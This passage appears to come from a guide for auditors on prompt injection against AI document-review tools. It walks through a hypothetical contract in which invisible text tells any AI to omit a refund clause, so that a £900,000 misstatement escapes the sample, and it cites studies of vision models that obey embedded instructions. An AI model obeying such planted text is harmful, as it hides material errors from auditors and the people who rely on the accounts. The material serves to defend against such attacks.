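Thienpreecha and Subramanian do not claim that the detector would work as well on real documents. All their files came from one generator with fourteen templates, and one program inserted all the hidden text. They did not test scans or attackers who adapt to the detector. They did test kinds of hiding left out of training, with uneven results. For one kind, the detector gave the altered file a higher score than its harmless counterpart in only 42% of pairs, below the 50% expected from guessing.

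### Ten altered files among 10,000

A third of the test files contained hidden instructions, while an auditor might expect very few in a client's documents. Suppose a client supplies 10,000 documents and someone has altered ten of them. The table applies the false alarm rates from the two studies to this example, on the assumption that the detector finds all ten.

| | At PhantomLint's rate (0.092%) | At the combined detector's rate (4.0%) |
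|---|---|---|
| Altered files flagged | 10 | 10 |
| Harmless files flagged | 9 | 400 |
| Share of flags that are right | 52% | 2.4% |

The combined detector's precision falls from 92.6% to 2.4% and its F1 from 0.960 to about 0.05 because there are far more harmless files for it to flag. It is no more likely to misclassify any given file. The table does not show that PhantomLint is the better tool, because the two studies used different documents and PhantomLint looks for a narrower range of text.

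Even 400 false alarms may be acceptable. If comparing a page with its extracted text takes two minutes, reviewing 410 files takes about 14 hours. The greater danger is that a reviewer who has dismissed 50 false alarms in a row will stop looking carefully.

Liu and Ming ran a scanner that checks a PDF's structure on 5,000 files from the web and 4,722 academic papers. It found signs of hidden text in 0.48% of the web files and 0.11% of the papers, but flagged the fonts in 6.8% of the papers. They inspected 30 of the font alarms and found that all were harmless, mostly a by-product of common typesetting software. A firm could therefore give hidden-text alarms priority over font alarms. The scanner took less than 0.3 seconds per paper, while OCR took more than 20, so a firm could scan every file and use OCR to compare the visible text with the extracted text only in files the scanner flags.

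### Reading the page by OCR

A firm can also give the model only the text that OCR reads from an image of each page, as the legal tool described earlier does. This keeps out invisible text and stored text that differs from the visible text, such as a false £1,840 behind a visible £18,400. Liu and Ming consider this the strongest defence against such differences, provided that the tool uses it every time. Google's Gemini web chat seemed to read short documents this way, and none of the 25 differences misled it in files of up to 80 pages. In a 120-page file, 21 of them did, and the chat showed no notice that the method had changed. A firm that relies on a supplier's tool should test it on long files as well as short ones.

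OCR does not remove instructions that are visible on the page, including small print that a person would skip. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, put instructions into documents and gave the documents to Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model that can read images. The model followed 71% of the instructions when it received the original text, 42% when it received text read by OCR, and 1% when it received the page image.

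*Render Before Reading* (2026) proposes that last method, giving the model untrusted text as an image, as a defence. The protection varies with the model and the request. The instructions in the previous comparison asked for an extra line or a different format. When an instruction in an image told Qwen to replace its whole answer, which is closer to making an audit tool report "no exception", it did so in 78% of cases. The other five models that Liu and colleagues tested did so in about 1% of cases or fewer. Qwen's score on questions that required two separate passages also fell from 59 to 37 when it received the text as an image. An approval check can require the same skill, because the amount and the approvers may be on different pages.

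OCR also adds errors. A PDF made on a computer normally stores the exact digits, and OCR replaces them with digits inferred from their shapes. In *FinCriticalED*, He, Qian and colleagues (2025) tested 13 systems on 859 pages of real financial documents, chosen partly for their complex layouts. The systems correctly preserved between 65.7% and 97.2% of the marked facts, such as amounts, dates and company names. Typical dangers were a lost decimal point and missing brackets around a negative number. One system scored 95.7% for overlap with the correct words but got only 54% of the currency symbols and units right. A firm should therefore measure errors in the amounts and names it needs.

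The type of OCR matters too. Traditional programs recognise characters from their shapes, while newer ones use models that also predict likely words. In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) scrambled the letters in some words and asked 15 systems to transcribe the pages. The traditional programs never restored the original words. The newer systems restored between none of them (Gemini 3 Flash) and 59% (olmOCR, a model built for reading documents). Such corrections may help an ordinary reader, but an auditor may need to know that a supplier's name has a letter out of place.

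A model used for transcription may follow an instruction in the text instead of copying it. When Liu and colleagues asked Qwen to copy text containing an instruction to replace the answer, it followed the instruction in 89 of 90 cases. Traditional OCR is therefore safer for comparing the page with the extracted text.

For PDFs made on a computer, a firm can keep the stored text for its exact digits, also run OCR on the page, and send important differences between the two to a person for review. This comparison would not have helped with the misread scan in the earlier example, because a plain scan has no stored text.

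### What to keep when a file is flagged

The reviewer first has to check whether the difference is harmless. In a searchable scan, for example, the invisible text layer should match the image apart from recognition errors. Even a genuine hidden instruction may not come from the person who supplied the document. The ICML organisers put one in every paper submitted in 2026, so a detector could have flagged thousands of papers whose authors had hidden nothing. Agarwal and colleagues also had a person check every review their trap flagged, in case its writer had only mentioned the hidden text. An auditor can ask the supplier for another copy of the invoice and compare the two files.

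Besides the usual record of the model's run, the audit file needs enough for another person to repeat this judgement:

| What to keep | What it lets a later reviewer check |
|---|---|
| The original file, unchanged, with its hash, sender and time of arrival | Whether the text was already there when the firm received the file |
| An image of the page | What a person would have seen |
| The extracted text, and any OCR text | What the model received and where the views differ |
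| The detector's version and settings, and the passage it flagged | Why the alarm occurred, and whether a later version would repeat it |
| The decision, with the reviewer's name, the time and the reason | How the team explained the difference and what it did next |

Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, recommends a similar package of evidence for values read from financial documents. The package links each value to the exact words and their place on the page, and lets the reviewer reject the software's reading without losing the original. Lonkar also suggests recording whether the reviewer corrected an error, accepted one, changed a correct answer or passed the case to someone else, which would show the firm over time how well its reviewers handle alarms. Lonkar has not tested this theoretical proposal.

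A tool that withholds suspicious text from the model should still preserve it, as Brazil's National Council of Justice advises, because a cleaned copy would lose evidence. The words may show what someone wanted the auditor to miss. For example, hidden text claiming a second approval suggests that the real approval is missing. The way someone inserted the text may also link the invoice to others from the same source.

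Automatic deletion can also damage harmless documents. All three of PhantomLint's alarms on the ICML papers were for legitimate text, and a tool that deleted whatever it flagged would have removed some of it without notice. Converting a PDF to page images also loses the hidden text, so a firm that converts every document on arrival should save the original first.

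## A contract-selection tool with an instruction planted in one contract

Planted text may do the most harm in a tool that chooses which documents an auditor reads, because nobody may open the ones it leaves out. The contract example in the FRC's 2026 guidance describes such a tool in enough detail to trace how a planted instruction could affect it.

The hypothetical firm in the example audits revenue. Auditors often test a sample of sales contracts to see whether the company has accounted for the revenue properly, and this firm wants its sample to concentrate on contracts where mistakes are more likely. The tool works in five steps:

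1. A program splits each contract into segments and gives each segment a fixed identifier.
2. A language model goes through each contract and extracts passages that may indicate risk, following a prompt that the firm's specialists wrote. Some passages are indicators in themselves, such as a bonus, a refund term or a length above a set limit. The tool records whether each of these is present.
3. Other passages need judgement, for example on whether the company should leave out of revenue some money that it may have to give back. The tool collects the passages for each of these indicators, and the model evaluates them with a prompt written for that indicator.
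4. A calculator combines the results into a risk score for each contract.
5. The contracts above a threshold become the sample. An auditor tests them in detail and can see which indicators each one had.

The model can refer a doubtful passage to an auditor. Apart from these referrals, nobody reviews the classification contract by contract. The audit team checks only that the overall result fits its understanding of the company.

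The FRC lists four ways the output could be deficient. The extraction prompt may ask for the wrong content, the model may fail to extract what the prompt asks for, the model may misjudge what it extracts, or the weights and threshold may be wrong. The list does not include an instruction planted in a contract, although one could cause the model to miss or misjudge a passage. The FRC does say its examples leave out some relevant risks.

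This gap matters because the firm treats the tool's performance in testing as "a good proxy" for its performance on real audits. That assumption is unreasonable when someone has altered a contract to defeat the tool.

### One risky contract among 400

This case and its figures are hypothetical. A company that makes industrial printers has 400 sales contracts for the year ending 31 December 2026, and the tool selects those that score above 50. Contract 217, dated 18 December, is for £900,000. Clause 14 lets the customer return the printers for a full refund until the end of March. The customer will probably return them, so the company should have left the sale out of the year's revenue, but it recorded the full £900,000. The auditor treats a revenue error above £500,000 as material, meaning it could affect the decisions of people who rely on the accounts.

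Someone has added an instruction to the contract file in text that a reader cannot see on the page. The instruction is for any AI system to leave out the refund clause, and the model follows it.

| Indicator | Score without the planted text | Score with it |
|---|---|---|
| Refund term | 30 | 0 |
| Revenue the company may have to give back | 35 | 0 |
| Delivery in stages | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 75 | 10 |

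The model never extracts clause 14, and this single omission removes 65 points because the evaluation prompt then contains no passage about refunds. The model also never reports the clause as doubtful, so the option to refer doubtful passages to an auditor does not help.

The tool selects 40 contracts and rejects 360, including contract 217. The auditor tests the 40, finds two small errors that the company corrects, and concludes that revenue is free of material error. In the FRC's example, the audit file lists the selected contracts, their risk indicators and the tests on them. Another auditor could follow all of this work without coming across contract 217.

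The tests do not support a conclusion about all 400 contracts. Under the FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 500* (2025), testing items an auditor chose for a particular reason provides no evidence about the rest of the population. Assurance about the other 360 has to come from confidence in the tool and from other procedures. Some of those procedures might still reveal the error. If the customer returns the printers in February, an auditor who reviews refunds after the year end could trace the payment to contract 217, but if the customer waits until late March, the auditor may already have finished.

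### The same method in reverse

Contract 305 is an ordinary £40,000 sale with no right to a refund. Planted text makes the model report a refund term, which raises the score from 10 to 75, and the tool selects the contract. An auditor looks for the refund clause and cannot find it. The mistake probably wastes an hour of work, but searching for the clause may lead the auditor to the planted text.

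The auditor could accept the false finding if they read only the extracted text, where a planted clause could look genuine. But the company would have a reason to object to removing revenue that it had recorded correctly, and it could produce the signed contract as proof. The company is unlikely to object if the auditor fails to select contract 217.

The FRC's *ISA (UK) 530 (Updated September 2025)* (2025), the standard on sampling, makes a similar distinction. Auditors are mainly concerned about samples that wrongly suggest there is no material error, because these are more likely to lead to the wrong opinion. A sample that wrongly suggests an error usually leads to extra work, which shows that the first conclusion was incorrect.

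False indicators can also hide real exceptions if the firm tests a fixed number of contracts. If it tested only the 40 with the highest scores, contract 305 would push another contract off the list. Someone who planted false indicators in 20 harmless contracts could push up to 20 risky ones off the list without altering them. The threshold in the FRC's example prevents this, but the extra contracts would still take up the auditor's time.

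### Logs, reruns and quotation checks

A complete log entry for contract 217 would contain clause 14, the planted text and an answer that omits the refund term. Someone who read the entry could explain the error, but it is one of 400, and its low score gives nobody a reason to open it.

Running the tool again sends the model the same planted text. If the text works nine times out of ten on this contract, a second run has a 10% chance of reporting clause 14. The firm would also have to look into every contract whose score changed between the runs, and many scores may change for harmless reasons.

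Contract 217 would also pass a quotation check, because the model's only quotation, about delivery in stages, does appear in the contract. Such a check cannot reveal an omission, as in the earlier example of the missed lawsuit.

The firm could make omissions easier to find by changing the prompt to require a label for every segment. Since each segment has an identifier, a simple program could reject any answer that skips one. The model might still label clause 14 "no indicator", but a person or another program could then check that label against the clause.

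### Sampling the rejected contracts

A random sample of 60 of the 360 rejected contracts has a one in six chance of including contract 217. To raise the chance to 95%, the auditor would have to read 342 of them. Random sampling works much better when the tool makes the same mistake often. If it had missed 16 risky contracts, a sample of 60 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time.

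The auditor can improve the chance of finding a large contract by weighting the sample by value, a method that the sampling standard describes. It treats each pound, rather than each contract, as an item to select. Suppose the rejected contracts are worth £36 million in total. For 60 selections, the interval is

£36,000,000 / 60 = £600,000

The auditor lists the contracts with a running total of their values, picks a random pound in the first £600,000, and reads the contracts containing that pound and every 600,000th pound after it. Any contract worth at least £600,000 is certain to be selected, so the auditor will read contract 217. A £40,000 contract has a one in 15 chance of selection, compared with one in six in the simple random sample. This trade-off is usually worthwhile when the aim is to find material errors. The values should come from the ledger, because planted text could also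 change the amounts the model extracts.

Someone who knew the method could split a large sale into several small contracts, which is one reason to vary the selection from year to year. The FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 240 (Revised May 2021)* (2025), the standard on fraud, requires an element of unpredictability in the choice of audit procedures.

### Checks on all 400 contracts

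Software can also check every contract without relying on the model's score. The FRC suggests using fixed rules or a second model to catch a model's mistakes, but gives no test results for either.

A keyword search program could list every contract that contains a word such as "refund" or "return" but for which the model reported no refund term. The program does not follow instructions in the text, so the list would include contract 217. It would also include harmless contracts that mention the return of confidential papers or state that the company gives no refunds. If the list had 70 contracts, checking them at two minutes each would take the auditor less than two and a half hours.

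The search would miss a clause that lets the customer "send the goods back and recover the price". Contracts express the same term in many ways, which is one reason for using a language model. The search would also miss a refund clause that is visible on the page but missing from the file's stored text. Running optical character recognition on the page and searching the resulting text would cover that case.

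A second model that reviews only the first model's extracts will not see clause 14. To see it, the second model has to read the contract itself, so it also receives the planted text. The peer-review tests showed that whether such text works depends on the model.

The firm also has to decide how to combine the two models' scores. If the second model gives contract 217 its proper score of 75 and the first gives it 10, the average is 42.5, so the tool still rejects the contract. The firm could avoid this by using the higher score, or by sending contracts whose scores differ widely to a person.

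As with invoices, sending each contract in its own request keeps the instruction planted in contract 217 from affecting the other 399, as long as the evaluation step does not combine passages from several contracts. It does not protect the evaluation of contract 217, because that request still includes the instruction.

The firm could go further and send each segment to the model separately. Text planted near clause 3 could then no longer affect how the model reads clause 14. But someone could still plant text beside clause 14, and the model might misread a clause that depends on a definition in another segment. Sending segments separately would therefore work better as an extra check for simple indicators, such as refund terms, than as a way to evaluate the whole contract.

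**Comparing the page with the extracted text** could flag the planted text in contract 217 whatever the contract's score. It would miss an instruction visible in the small print of a long annex, and the detector tests showed that it can raise false alarms.

The comparison is also the check most likely to show that someone has tampered with the file. An auditor who finds clause 14 through a keyword search will see an ordinary clause on the page and may assume that the model overlooked it, then correct the score without learning about the planted text. When a model misses a plainly worded clause, the reviewer should therefore check the extracted text as well as the page.

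The auditor can also ask customers to confirm the terms of their contracts. The FRC's evidence standard suggests this, and adds that customers can confirm that no side agreement exists. A dishonest customer could still help hide the refund term. The auditor should use the ledger to choose the customers to ask, because the tool's selection would leave out contract 217.

The table shows how each control would work in the two cases.

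| Control | Contract 217: real refund clause missed | Contract 305: false refund clause reported |
|---|---|---|
| Complete log | Explains the error if someone opens the entry | Explains the error, and the auditor has a reason to open the entry |
| Second run | May repeat the error | May repeat the error |
| Quotation check | Finds nothing wrong | Catches an invented quotation, but not one taken from the planted text |
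| Random sample of 60 rejected contracts | Includes the contract one time in six | Not needed, because an auditor already reads the contract |
| Value-weighted sample of 60 | Always includes the contract | Not needed |
| Keyword search | Finds the clause if it contains a listed word | May support the false report if the planted text contains a listed word |
| Second model | Depends on the model | Depends on the model |
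| Separate request for each contract | Does not help | Does not help |
| Comparing page and extracted text | Finds the planted text if it is not visible | Finds the planted text if it is not visible |
| Customer confirmation | Reveals the clause if the auditor asks this customer | Shows that there is no such clause |

A keyword search and a page comparison are easy to run on 400 files. The search misses instructions with unusual wording, and the comparison misses planted text that is visible on the page. A value-weighted sample would still include any large contract that both had missed.

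### Investigating the planted text

Suppose the page comparison flags contract 217 in February 2027. The 2021 edition of the FRC's fraud standard still applies, because the company's financial year began before 15 December 2026. The standard lets auditors accept documents as genuine unless they have reason to believe otherwise. If they believe that a document may not be authentic, or that someone has changed its terms without telling them, they must investigate.

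The new edition no longer contains the sentence about accepting documents as genuine. The FRC's *Feedback Statement and Impact Assessment* (2026) explains that auditors may still accept them as genuine and need not design procedures specifically to look for signs of tampering. A firm can therefore comply without comparing the page and text of every contract. But if a comparison reveals planted text, the auditor has reason to doubt that the contract is genuine.

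The FRC's evidence standard applies to any doubt about the reliability of evidence, so the auditor would have to act even if one accepts that contract 217 is authentic, since both sides agreed to its visible terms. The auditor must decide what further work would resolve the doubt and consider how the doubt affects the rest of the audit.

The next step is to find out when someone added the text. One warning sign in the FRC's fraud standard is a file last edited after the date it was supposedly final. If someone edited contract 217 on 20 January, after the auditor had asked for the contracts, suspicion would fall on the company's staff. The auditor can also ask the customer for its own copy. If that copy doesn't contain the planted text, someone probably added it to the company's copy later. If both copies contain it, either side could be responsible, and the target may have been the other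 side's contract-review software rather than the auditor's.

### Possible fraud and other evidence

The fraud standard defines fraud as an intentional act by managers, employees or outsiders that uses deception to gain an unjust or illegal advantage. An instruction to conceal a refund clause may fit this definition, but the auditor does not decide whether anyone has broken the law. The auditor's main concern is whether fraud has caused a material misstatement in the accounts. Here revenue is £900,000 too high, and auditors must already presume a risk of fraud in revenue.

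The planted text would matter even if the model had ignored it and the company had accounted for the refund correctly. The accounts would contain no error, but someone would still have tried to mislead a reader of the contract. The new edition requires less work on a suspected fraud that is clearly inconsequential. But according to the FRC, an auditor who is unsure whether a fraud is clearly inconsequential should treat it as if it is not.

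Fraud is also unlikely to be an isolated event. If an error may result from fraud and managers may be involved, the FRC requires the auditor to reassess the risks of fraud, whatever the size of the error. The auditor must also consider possible collusion when deciding whether earlier audit evidence is still reliable.

Suppose the upload records show that the file for contract 217 came from a sales director who handled 35 of the 400 contracts. The tool selected four of these and rejected 31. When errors have something in common, the FRC's sampling standard suggests finding all the items that share the feature and extending the tests to them. The auditor would therefore read all 31 rejected contracts as they appear on the page. The four already tested may need more work if those tests relied on the director's explanations. The auditor would also have reason to doubt any invoices, delivery notes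 and answers that the director supplied for other parts of the audit.

The sampling standard allows an auditor to treat an error in a sample as a one-off only in extremely rare circumstances, when further work has shown with a high degree of certainty that the rest of the population is unaffected. It would be difficult to show this for the contracts other than 217, because whoever planted the text meant it to stay hidden.

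### Repeating the selection and reporting the matter

The selection of the 40 contracts is also in doubt now. The firm could remove the planted text from a copy of contract 217 and run the tool again to see how much the text had changed the score. But a new run on all 400 contracts would still include any planted text that the comparison had missed. It would be safer to select more contracts from the ledger, by value, date and salesperson, and have an auditor read the pages. If the tool had put passages from contract 217 in the same prompt as passages from other contracts, it would have to evaluate those contracts again too.

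The work may extend to earlier years. The AUASB's new Australian fraud standard, based on the same international revision as the new UK edition, requires the partner in charge to consider any effect on previous audits, unless the matter is clearly inconsequential. If the sales director also supplied last year's contracts, the firm could run the page comparison on those files. The firm should also alert the people who maintain the tool, because other audit teams may be relying on it.

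The auditor normally reports suspected fraud to managers at least one level above the people who seem to be involved. If the suspects include managers, the FRC also requires the auditor to tell those who oversee them, usually the board or its audit committee. For public interest entities, such as listed companies, the auditor must invite the company to investigate and must inform the authorities if the company does not investigate.

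UK law can forbid the auditor from alerting the company, for example when the auditor has to report suspected money laundering. The team may need legal advice before it asks the sales director about the planted text. Asking directly could also lead someone to delete other files. The audit file must include the auditor's communications about fraud with managers, the board and regulators.

If the company removes the £900,000 from revenue and the extra work finds nothing else, the auditor may still be able to give a normal opinion. If the auditor cannot establish whether fraud has caused other material errors, correcting contract 217 will not be enough, and the auditor must consider how the remaining doubt affects the opinion.
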